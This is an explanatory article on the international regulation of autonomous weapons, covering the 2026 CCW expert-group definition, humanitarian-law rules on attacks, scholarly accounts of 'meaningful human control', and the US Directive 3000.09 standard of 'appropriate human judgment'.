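# Meaningful human control and appropriate human judgment in the regulation of autonomous weapons

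## Autonomous weapons, the law of attack and the forums where states negotiate

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without human intervention. Some naval guns that shoot down incoming missiles already work this way, as do mines in a cruder form. Governments took up the subject in 2013. That spring, Heyns (2013) alerted the UN Human Rights Council to these weapons in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*. Later that year, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that limits or bans particular weapons, agreed to discuss them in Geneva. Delegates have met there every year since.

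Much of the argument among states has been about what to call the role that people must keep. Campaigners and many governments ask for "meaningful human control", by which they mean that people should have enough information, time and power over each attack to direct its effects and answer for it. The United States requires its own forces' autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

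### What counts as an autonomous weapon

For more than a decade the Geneva talks had no agreed definition of autonomous weapons, and some governments saw no need for one. In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States recalled its view that a working definition was unnecessary because the law of war applies to every weapon. But it conceded that delegations were reaching different conclusions partly because they had no common idea of which weapons they were discussing.

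On 4 September 2026 the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), the CCW body that handles the subject, settled on a description of what it calls lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Paragraph 25 of its report (CCW/GGE.1/2026/3) describes a LAWS as a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with loss of life as the result, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

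Since no person picks the individual target, the weapon works from a target profile, the set of sensed characteristics that makes it treat something as a target. The International Committee of the Red Cross's position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) gives as examples the shape, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at the University of Exeter, describes how the Israeli Harpy uses such a profile. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that circles until it finds something to strike. Operators can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signatures and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar goes silent.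 People have decided beforehand that hostile radars are lawful targets, built the library and set how close a match has to be, but they do not know which radar the Harpy will hit or when.

Paragraph 25 covers a weapon like this even though people chose the kind of target. It leaves out weapons whose users have determined the specific target or a "specific group of targets". In the debate of 31 August, transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have chosen every member of the group. Ireland considered the whole exclusion a loophole, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes more outdated the longer a weapon flies and the further it travels. The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept his wording and read an explanation into the record.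 According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, he explained that a specific group includes a particular formation that personnel have identified, but not a class of objects from which the system makes its own choice.

Sari describes two of the remaining difficulties in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026). Earlier drafts used the phrase "functionally integrated" components, which excluded anything a weapon could work without. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery, for example, was not part of the weapon because the battery can fire without the data. The new wording, "operating together", is looser. If one sensor in a network finds a target, another node confirms it and a third fires, and these roles shift from hour to hour, nobody may be able to say in advance which combination is the weapon system. The Chair told delegates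 that the new wording means the same as the old, but Sari doubts this.

The other difficulty is the word "capable", which, read literally, could make a sensor part of a weapon merely because its data might feed an autonomous attack. The Chair's explanation somewhat strengthens Sari's point, since he recorded that the test is what a system can do, not what it was designed for. The word "lethal" is read the same way, so a system able to kill falls within the description even if a particular use of it only wrecks a vehicle. The paragraph is expressly without prejudice to future understandings, and a later negotiation could reopen all of it.

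An older vocabulary sorts weapons by a person's role in the "loop" of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires only after someone approves the engagement. With a human on the loop, it can fire by itself while someone watches and is able to stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody is in a position to intervene. According to Schmitt and Thurnher's *Out of the Loop*, debate over whether that last arrangement is lawful grew rapidly after *Losing Humanity*, a November 2012 report by the advocacy organisation Human Rights Watch. These labels do not match the legal category. A naval gun that fires at missiles under a sailor's supervision is an on-the-loop weapon, but the ICRC still counts it as autonomous. Almost all autonomous systems now in use, with the obvious exception of mines, have a supervisor who can intervene, and militaries typically use them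 against missiles, radars and warships in places without civilians. The labels also do not indicate how much the person in or on the loop knows, or how long they have to think.

### The law of attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, has no rule written specifically for autonomous weapons, but its general rules on attacks apply to them. Those rules are set out most fully in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions.

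The rule of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives, never on civilians or civilian objects. Nobody may therefore use a weapon that they cannot direct at a specific military objective. For weapons that work from target profiles, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2023) reports that lawyers disagree about whether a whole class of targets can count as a "specific" objective.

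Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The test depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, whatever happens afterwards. For autonomous weapons, the United States' *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) argues that this expectation should account for the civilians likely to be in the area while the weapon is operating and how well its autonomous functions perform.

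Article 57 of the Protocol adds precautions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. The article also imposes a broader duty to take constant care to spare civilians throughout a military operation.

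Article 36 applies much earlier, when a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Each state carries out its own review and need not publish the result.

Several military powers, including the United States, Israel, India, Pakistan and Türkiye, are not party to the Protocol. Much of its content still binds them as customary law, which develops from the general practice of states, but they do not accept that every article is customary law. The difference came up on the last day of the September session, when Türkiye said, according to the United Nations transcript, that wherever the report uses "must" it reflects only the obligations each state already has, and that it was up to each state to conduct legal reviews on that basis.

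Autonomous weapons strain these rules because they select individual targets after activation, when the person's part may be over. Someone who fires an ordinary missile at a chosen building, by contrast, can check the building first. The ICRC concludes that before activating an autonomous weapon, commanders must satisfy themselves that every strike it might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as it stays active. It regards this as possible only under strict limits, because people cannot hand the legal determinations to a machine.

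Sari thinks this cannot be right as it stands. Writing for the Lieber Institute, he argues that the duty to verify attaches to the particular object, and that knowing rocket launchers are lawful targets does not help anyone tell whether a sensor has just detected a launcher or an ice-cream van. When the weapon is activated, there is nothing yet to verify. Either the weapon returns the decision to a person before it strikes, which slows the attack, or it does some of the verifying itself, or it holds fire whenever it cannot handle the case, which makes it less useful. Sari adds that if humans had to make every legal determination in advance, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, a conclusion the ICRC does not draw. The gap between the two positions probably matters less over open sea, where the weapon has only incoming missiles to match, than in a town, where a sensor could detect many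 kinds of object. The dispute is over which part of an attack needs a person, and "meaningful human control" and "appropriate human judgment" are both attempts to answer that question.

### Prohibiting some, restricting the rest

Most proposals for new rules take a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the use of all others. The approach assumes that some of these weapons can be used lawfully, and the disagreement is over which ones to prohibit. The ICRC would ban unpredictable systems and those that target people. It would limit the rest by type of target, duration, area and scale, keep them away from civilians and require a supervisor who can intervene. Human Rights Watch (2021) also wanted a ban on systems that target people, along with an obligation to ensure that other autonomous weapons cannot be used without meaningful human control. The phrase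 is important in that proposal because it sets the condition for using any autonomous weapon that is not banned.

States could also fill both tiers with rules that already exist. The ICRC feared something close to this in the summer of 2026. The draft then before the experts prohibited using LAWS whose effects in an attack nobody could anticipate and limit as IHL requires, which largely repeats the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks. It contained no ban on targeting people, and the drafters had removed an earlier rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked for both, so that the text would do more than restate the law, and urged states to keep the rest as a basis for negotiations.

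### Consensus in Geneva, votes in New York

The CCW dates from 1980 and has 128 parties (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). It consists of a short framework treaty and a set of protocols, each on one kind of weapon or hazard, such as incendiary weapons or blinding lasers. States join the protocols separately. A binding CCW rule on autonomous weapons would most likely be another protocol.

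After three years of informal meetings, the parties created the GGE in 2016, and it first met in 2017. Despite its name, it is a meeting of government delegations. All parties may take part, and Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* notes that other states, international organisations and non-governmental groups may too. Its latest mandate, for 2024 to 2026, was to agree by consensus on the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". That phrase left open whether the instrument would be a treaty, a political declaration or something weaker.

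Consensus here means that no party objects. There is no vote, so one government can block a text that all the others support. In 2021 the group could not agree on how its report should reflect its own deliberations. Under the latest mandate, the Chair revised a draft, known as the "rolling text", after each round of talks. The CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) came with the proviso that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus", so a paragraph that seemed settled could be reopened even at the end of the talks.

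The group can only make recommendations. The parties make the decisions, above all at a Review Conference, held about every five years. There they can adopt new protocols, endorse the experts' work and give the group a new mandate, including one to negotiate, but again only by consensus. The Chair presented his report to the preparatory meeting in September and listed two recommendations for the November conference: that it consider and endorse the set of elements, and that it decide how the group's work should continue, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

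In the UN General Assembly in New York, each of the 193 members has one vote, and a simple majority, or two-thirds on important questions, can pass a resolution even if some states object. These resolutions do not generally bind states, but the Assembly can launch treaty negotiations and adopt the resulting treaty. In 2013 it adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by vote, days after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked the same text at a conference that required consensus. Human Rights Watch named the Assembly as a possible forum for an autonomous weapons treaty as early as 2021.

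Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that 76 states, including 70 CCW parties, supported moving to negotiations by September 2026. Those 70 are a majority of the parties, but the CCW's procedure does not let a majority decide, which makes another forum attractive. However, a treaty adopted over the objections of the main military powers would not bind them unless they chose to join. Russia told the preparatory meeting that taking the issue to another forum would be counterproductive.

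Drafters who need consensus will also often look for wording that each government can read in its own way. The September report settled on "control and human judgement", and Human Rights Watch welcomed it for affirming that both are required for compliance with international law. Türkiye joined the consensus after stating, according to the United Nations transcript, that these references "do not establish new legal standards beyond existing IHL" and do not call for constant direct human control. A word that governments cannot read in different ways can prevent agreement on a text. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported from Geneva that Russia refused to accept "negotiate" at the Review Conference in November 2026. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

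## Meaningful human control: origin and components

The demand for "meaningful human control" grew out of an argument about British policy. On 26 March 2013 Lord Astor of Hever, a junior defence minister, told the House of Lords that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". A month later Article 36, a British organisation that shares its name with the Protocol's rule on weapon reviews, published *Killer Robots* (2013). The paper compared the minister's promise with a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, and the two were hard to reconcile.

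The doctrine note describes an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor, who can then authorise an attack. According to the note, it would then be "only a small technical step" to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors without human authorisation. The ministry considered this "entirely legal", provided that the controlling system properly assessed distinction, proportionality and the other principles of IHL.

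Article 36 concluded that a promise of "human control" meant little by itself. Someone always sets a few parameters of an autonomous weapon's mission, so a government can claim human control over almost any weapon. Article 36 asked Britain to commit to "meaningful human control over individual attacks" and set three minimum requirements. First, the people who plan and carry out an attack need adequate information about the target area, why the system suggested each object as a target, the aims of the mission and the weapon's likely effects. Second, a human operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Third, those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

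In a background paper for the Geneva talks, Article 36 (2016) later reduced the reasoning to two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantive sense. These premises imply that some human control is necessary and that a token amount is not enough. "Meaningful" stands for whatever amount is enough, and Article 36 accepts that the word needs further definition.

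This argument rules out two extremes, and most real weapons lie between them. Few governments would dispute the first premise, since a person has to launch even the Harpy. The second premise contributes more, because it makes control depend on what a person knows and understands. But it does not specify how much the person has to know, and most later writing on the phrase addresses that question.

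### Control over each attack

The words "over individual attacks" were an important part of the original demand. IHL requires people to make judgments about verification and proportionality for each attack. Article 36 infers that a machine may not move from one attack to the next until a person has made those judgments again. Otherwise a commander could approve a large operation as a single "attack" based on its expected overall results, even if many of its strikes would be unlawful individually.

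An attack can still involve several strikes on several objects, as Article 36 acknowledges, and the law does not specify how far apart they may be. A state could therefore accept the demand and then describe a long search over a wide area as one attack. People also began to use the phrase without its ending. *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a 2014 paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), noted that some people now meant control over weapon systems and others meant control over a weapon's critical functions (selecting and attacking targets).

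### What the lists require

The fullest early list came from Heather Roff, then a researcher at Oxford and Arizona State University, and Richard Moyes of Article 36, who coined the phrase. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, proposed four elements:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent. It behaves as expected within known limits, fails without causing a catastrophe and lets its operator find out what it is doing and why.
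- The user has accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context in which it will operate.
- A person acts while that information is still current, and there is a potential for timely intervention afterwards.
- People are accountable to a certain standard, including those in the organisations that produce the system.

The third element is weaker than it may look, because "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days, and another machine may intervene where people are too slow.

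Much of the list depends on predictability, which depends partly on where the weapon is used. In settings of equal complexity, a larger area or a longer flight means less control, because people and vehicles come and go and the commander's aims may change. Article 36's paper of the same month adds that a large area of sea can be easier to understand than a small area of land. The same weapon can therefore be under meaningful control in one launch but not in another.

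Roff and Moyes also describe control as extending from design, acquisition and training before a war, through each attack, to accountability afterwards. During the fighting, however, they insist on control at the tactical level, where people decide on particular attacks. In their view, a general who approves a campaign does not thereby control the attacks within it. They want each element to be "sufficient" but leave the meaning of that word to political negotiation.

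In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, start from weapons that armed forces already use without controversy. They ask the reader to imagine someone in a room who presses a button to fire a weapon whenever a light bulb goes on. This person has no meaningful control, because the light gives no information about the target or the consequences. A fighter pilot who launches a missile at an aircraft beyond visual range also depends entirely on sensors and computers, and may have only seconds to decide. Horowitz and Scharre still consider this pilot to be in control, because the pilot knows what the missile does and uses the sensor data to judge whether to fire.

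They derive three components from cases like these. The first is that operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons. The second is that operators have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their actions are lawful. The third is that developers design and test the weapon, and armed forces train its operators, to ensure effective control over its use.

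Horowitz and Scharre contrast this with a stricter 2014 list from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group on the issue. The group wanted commanders to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area, time to deliberate, and a means of rapidly aborting the attack. Horowitz and Scharre object that commanders have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that a thrown rock cannot be called back. They argue that a definition that would also prohibit weapons as old as the sling cannot show what is new about autonomy.

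This is a good objection to the word "full", but it is less convincing against the ability to abort. Someone who throws a rock has already chosen what to hit, and the rock lands a moment later, whereas a loitering munition may select its target hours after launch, when the launch crew's information is out of date. Using accepted weapons as the standard also assumes that people already have enough control over them. In Geneva, CNAS (2015) told delegates that the components helped explain how people control non-autonomous weapons, but left open whether states should adopt the concept.

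*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, published by the ICRC and SIPRI in 2020, distinguishes three kinds of control measure, which are close to rules that a treaty could contain. The first applies to the weapon and includes limits on its targets, its area and time of operation, and its effects, along with ways to deactivate it. The second applies to the environment, such as using the weapon only where there are no civilians, or keeping civilians out while it is active. The third concerns human-machine interaction, above all letting the user supervise the weapon and intervene where necessary. The measures on the environment are unusual in this literature because they can increase control without changing the machine or its operator.

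Human Rights Watch's *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* divides meaningful human control differently, into decision-making, technological, and operational components. The decision-making components are the operator's understanding of the surroundings and of what the system might identify as a target, and enough time to deliberate. The technological components are predictability, reliability, the ability to pass relevant information to the operator, and a person's ability to intervene after activation. The operational components limit when and where the weapon can operate and what it can target. These components overlap heavily with the ICRC and SIPRI measures, though Human Rights Watch gives more attention to the operator's thinking.

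### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, thought that such lists lacked a theory of control to explain why those items belonged on them. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), they took one from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it can respond to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia who cannot go into the street to help an injured person recognises the reason to go but is unable to act on it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous weapon as part of the process by which people act, and derive two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

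The first condition, tracking, requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software or machinery separate people from the effects. Its behaviour would have to change accordingly if the relevant facts changed or the people behind it had different reasons. Good results alone do not show this. One image classifier learned to tell wolves from huskies, apparently without error, by checking for snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

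Under the second condition, tracing, at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, its capabilities and its possible effects in the world. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately react to them morally because of what the system does and the role they occupy.

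Suppose a commander sends a Harpy to destroy an enemy radar, but would call off the attack if a bus full of civilians stopped beside it. The Harpy breaks off if the radar falls silent, as the commander would want, but it dives even if the bus arrives, because the radar signal stays the same. It therefore fails the tracking condition where buses might turn up, and comes much closer to meeting it where civilians are reliably absent.

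The launch also satisfies tracing if the commander knows that the Harpy cannot detect a bus and expects to answer for the strike. It does not if only the engineers know about this limitation and they regard the weapon's use as the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but believes that the Harpy can recognise civilians. In that case, no single person has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, a situation that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe as a responsibility gap.

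This account does not require anyone to approve each attack shortly before it happens, although some critics of autonomous weapons do. Nathan Wood, of Hamburg University of Technology, likewise argues that armed forces may permissibly deploy systems that select and engage targets without human oversight at the time. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven reject the view that following NATO's targeting procedures is enough to secure control, because a commander can complete every step without understanding the weapon. They conclude that if the robots of their day began attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment, those attacks would not be under meaningful human control.

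A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack can satisfy both conditions, so control can serve a bad purpose. This makes sense as an account of blame, since the commander is plainly culpable, but a treaty would still need other rules to forbid the attack. The word "relevant" would also be difficult to apply, because the reasons that a system tracks may be those of its operator, its designers or even legislators, and people can disagree about whose should count.

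### Where the lists agree and differ

| List | What people must know | What people must do | Limits on the weapon and its use | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36, 2013 | Target area, reason for each target, aims, effects | Start the attack by a positive action | Only the limit to individual attacks | A separate requirement |
| Roff and Moyes | Outcome sought, technology, context | Act in time, with a potential for intervention | Predictable, reliable and transparent technology | A separate requirement |
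| Horowitz and Scharre | Enough to ensure lawfulness | Make an informed, conscious decision | Design and testing for effective control | Follows from informed decisions |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | One person must understand the system and its effects | No set action at the time of attack | Behaviour must respond to human reasons | The same person must understand that others may hold them responsible |
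| ICRC and SIPRI, 2020 | No separate category | Supervise, and intervene where necessary | Targets, area, time, effects and surroundings | No separate category |
| Human Rights Watch, 2020 | Surroundings and likely targets | Deliberate, and be able to intervene | Targets, area and time, plus reliable technology | No separate component |

All six lists exclude the person who simply fires whenever a light bulb comes on. The lists differ more on what happens after launch. Human Rights Watch wants people to be able to intervene, while Horowitz and Scharre reject a general requirement to be able to abort or retarget a weapon in flight. The lists also differ, less obviously, on whether one person must have the whole picture. Horowitz and Scharre think this is unnecessary as long as each person answers for their own part. Tracing, by contrast, requires someone who both understands the system and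 is aware of being answerable for it. Article 36's 2016 paper similarly calls for an informed judgment, at some point, that combines information about the aim, the technology and the context.

### Whether every weapon needs the same control

Daniele Amoroso, an international lawyer, and Guglielmo Tamburrini, a philosopher of science, doubt that any single standard of meaningful human control could work. Their paper *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) compares two weapons that both count as autonomous under the United States' definition. Germany's MANTIS is a defensive system that targets objects rather than people, and its autonomy has gone unchallenged in international forums. A newer version of the Harpy can search an area for up to nine hours, during which civilians may come into range, and its ability to discriminate between targets is limited.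 Requiring a person to approve every shot might suit the Harpy but would make little sense for MANTIS, which is built to stop incoming fire. A requirement loose enough for MANTIS could leave the Harpy under too little human control.

Amoroso and Tamburrini let the amount of control vary with the weapon and its use, but require people to keep three roles in every case. People must act as a fail-safe if the weapon malfunctions, remain responsible for its use, and exercise moral agency in decisions about life and death. Because nobody can fully predict how autonomous weapons will behave, a high level of control would apply by default. States could agree by consensus on exceptions for particular weapons and uses if less control would still preserve all three roles.

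Under this proposal, a government that wants more restrictions could use consensus to block an exception. Consensus usually has the opposite effect in Geneva, where a government that wants fewer restrictions can block a new rule. But the military powers would first have to accept the default, and they would have little reason to do so if they expected other states to refuse exceptions for weapons the military powers already own. The proposal is strongest as an answer to the complaint that meaningful human control would ban useful defensive systems. It is also more demanding than Horowitz and Scharre's approach, which allows control to vary mainly because it already varies.

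### Control across a military organisation

Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar at VU University Amsterdam, spoke to more than fifty military practitioners and attended targeting courses and exercises. She came to think participants in the debate were looking for control in the wrong place. Her *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, describes an F-16 pilot's routine mission to attack a military compound with satellite-guided bombs.

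Before take-off the pilot receives a description of the target, its coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage and a recommended choice of weapons. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander have already approved the target. The night is cloudy, with heavy rain, so the pilot will typically not see the compound. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the target, the bomb's computer suggests when to release, and the pilot presses the switch. The bomb then steers itself to the coordinates. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the target or carry out a legal analysis at any point during the flight.

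The pilot's role looks uncomfortably like that of Article 36's person at the button. One could reply that the pilot anticipates a particular effect on a known target, and Ekelhof grants that the case can be argued either way. But she thinks it is a mistake to ask only about the pilot, because other people set the objectives, chose the target, estimated the harm and selected the bomb. She proposes the term "distributed control" and suggests asking whether the military organisation as a whole ensures control over the critical decisions.

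In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) examines NATO's six-phase targeting cycle. Political leaders approve broad sets of targets before the cycle begins. Staff then develop and prioritise individual targets before anyone matches a weapon to them. Target selection, which participants in the autonomous weapons debate treat as a function of the weapon, is therefore spread over several phases and need not involve a weapon. Ekelhof cites an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 percent of the work of targeting. Autonomous technology used in that work might reduce human control long before a launch, or might increase it by giving staff a better understanding of the situation.

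After a 2024 conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna, Roff responded to interpretations that focus on the operator. In *Magnifying human confusion*, she writes that meaningful human control was always about the processes and rules that people create, and never about physical control over the weapon. The division into stages before, during and after a war partly supports her view. The Modern War Institute's *What is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* takes a similar view. It describes a hypothetical strike in which an autonomous weapon kills six noncombatants, and examines the control held by designers and campaign planners as well as by the operator.

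Ekelhof's example is still a problem for the stricter parts of Roff and Moyes' paper. They wrote that having a human at the operational level, above the tactical one, does not satisfy the requirement. In the F-16 mission, the people who checked that the compound was a lawful target worked at the operational level. If Roff and Moyes' test is read literally, an ordinary airstrike that few people regard as uncontrolled might fail it.

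The F-16 example gives less support to the claim that distributed control is enough for autonomous weapons. Someone in the chain of command had identified the specific compound and its coordinates and assessed the likely harm around it. When a Harpy searches for radars, nobody in the chain has done that for the particular radar it will strike, and adding up everyone's contributions does not supply the missing judgment. The responsibility gap between engineers and commander shows a further danger, since each person in a long chain can assume that someone else has understood the risk. Ekelhof would keep the concept of meaningful human control, which she thinks could still set the threshold for acceptable conduct if people apply it to the whole process.

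Article 36 has continued to give most weight to the moment of use. Its *Comments on GGE on LAWS rolling text dated 26 July 2024* (2024) accepts that control matters across a weapon's life cycle, but treats the earlier stages mainly as a chance to ensure that people can control the weapon later. Before the experts' session of March 2025, its *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* welcomed the draft's provisions on predictability and its limits on targets, duration, area and scale, but complained that the draft lacked a key element, a requirement that users adequately understand a system and its potential effects in the context of use. This requirement would rule out a launch by someone who did not know what might trigger a strike, though it would not oblige an operator to repeat all the work of the targeting staff.

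The Stop Killer Robots campaign took up the same point in *Box V* (2026), a statement to the experts on 4 March 2026. It called users' functional understanding of a system "a key component of meaningful human control" and maintained that people cannot be meaningfully responsible without such control. On 18 November 2026, the ICRC urged governments in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) not to delay if they wanted to keep "meaningful human control over the use of force". This wording is broader than the "individual attacks" of 2013, because a planner far from the battlefield can claim some control over the use of force without knowing anything about the next attack.

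## Appropriate human judgment: the United States directive and what it requires

The American phrase is a few months older than "meaningful human control". Ashton Carter, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, issued Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and Article 36 published its reply to the British minister the following April. The Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, reissued the directive in January 2023.

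Two people who helped to define meaningful human control also worked on the directive. Paul Scharre, who later wrote *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), led the working group that drafted the first version. Michael Horowitz ran the Pentagon office in charge of the 2023 revision and told reporters, in remarks published by Breaking Defense, that it was "not a major policy change". Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, likewise found clearer wording and more transparent governance, but few substantive changes. In the directive's main sentence, the Department of Defense changed "shall" in *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) to "will" in *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). This section describes the 2023 version, which the White House ordered the department to update in June 2026.

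### The sentence and whom it addresses

Under paragraph 1.2.a of the directive, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "will be designed" so that the people who command and operate them can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This provision requires the people who build and buy a weapon to make that judgment possible, so a commander who then launches the weapon without thinking has not breached it.

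The directive also requires anyone who authorizes, directs or operates one of these weapons to do so "with appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. The military departments must certify that operators have the training to exercise appropriate levels of judgment. If the weapon uses AI, the Defense Department's 2020 ethical principles also apply. The first of them states that personnel "will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care", which is the closest the directive comes to requiring people to use their judgment rather than only requiring that they be able to.

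The directive's glossary defines technical terms such as "operating state" and "state transition matrix", but not "judgment" or "appropriate". Readers have to infer what those words mean from the directive's other requirements. Testing and training must give enough confidence that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must also complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended, or else break off or get further input from the operator. Its interface must be understandable to trained operators, report the system's status and give them clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

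Most of these requirements concern whether the weapon does what someone intended. The directive defines an "unintended engagement" as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target, including unacceptable collateral damage. Designers must minimize the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to one. Under the glossary's definition, this means reducing the risk to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives, not achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets".

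The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a human in the loop. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the think tank CSIS before the revision, notes that the phrase "human in the loop" never appears in department policy. A weapon can select and attack targets with nobody watching it and still comply, provided it has passed the required reviews and its design allowed people to exercise enough judgment beforehand.

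### Which weapons need senior approval

The amount of scrutiny a weapon receives depends on how the directive classifies it. A weapon that selects and engages targets by itself counts as autonomous even if a supervisor can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to engage only targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected. The term "specific target groups" covers a particular formation of enemy tanks but not every tank of a given model. The expert group's text of September 2026 makes nearly the same distinction between the two classes.

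A weapon's classification can depend on how its crew uses it. Homing missiles that lock on to a target only after launch count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics "maximize the probability" that the only targets in view when the seeker switches on are those the operator chose. Such a missile would be hard to classify as semi-autonomous if it were fired into an area where the crew had not picked out any target.

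Autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Under Secretary for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for the first and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for the second. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the approval no longer covers it.

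The directive exempts four groups of weapons from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms, or installations with people in them, against sudden or massed attacks, and that target only objects;
- supervised autonomous weapons that target only objects in order to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
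- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to objects.

| Weapon | Class under the directive | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Homing missile fired at an aircraft the pilot has chosen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles approaching a crewed warship | Autonomous, in an exempt defensive use | No |
| Loitering munition that searches an area for any hostile radar | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
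| Supervised sentry gun that selects people as targets | Autonomous | Yes, twice |
| Mine | Outside the directive | No |

The directive's exemptions from senior review do not cover autonomous weapons that select people as targets, even when an operator supervises the weapon and it is defending a base. The ICRC would ban such weapons, whereas the directive allows senior Pentagon officials to approve them. Commanders need the same approval to put an exempt system to another use, such as having a ship's missile-defence gun select people on shore as targets.

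Exempt weapons do not need the senior review, but the rest of the directive still applies to them, including the sentence on judgment and the requirements for testing, training and legal review. The directive does not cover mines, cyber capabilities or unguided munitions. Leaving out mines is a little odd, since they are less discriminating than almost any other weapon, though other rules govern them.

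### What the reviewers check

Before development, the three officials must verify that the design lets people exercise appropriate judgment "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". This wording matters to the dispute over terms because it lets the judgment take place during planning, possibly hours before the weapon finds a target. The officials also check that the design and its planned use account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. There must be plans for testing, and lawyers must have completed a preliminary review.

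By the second review, the weapon's capabilities, interface, doctrine and training must "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate judgment. Tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment, the data or the pattern of use that could cause failures. A full legal review must also be complete.

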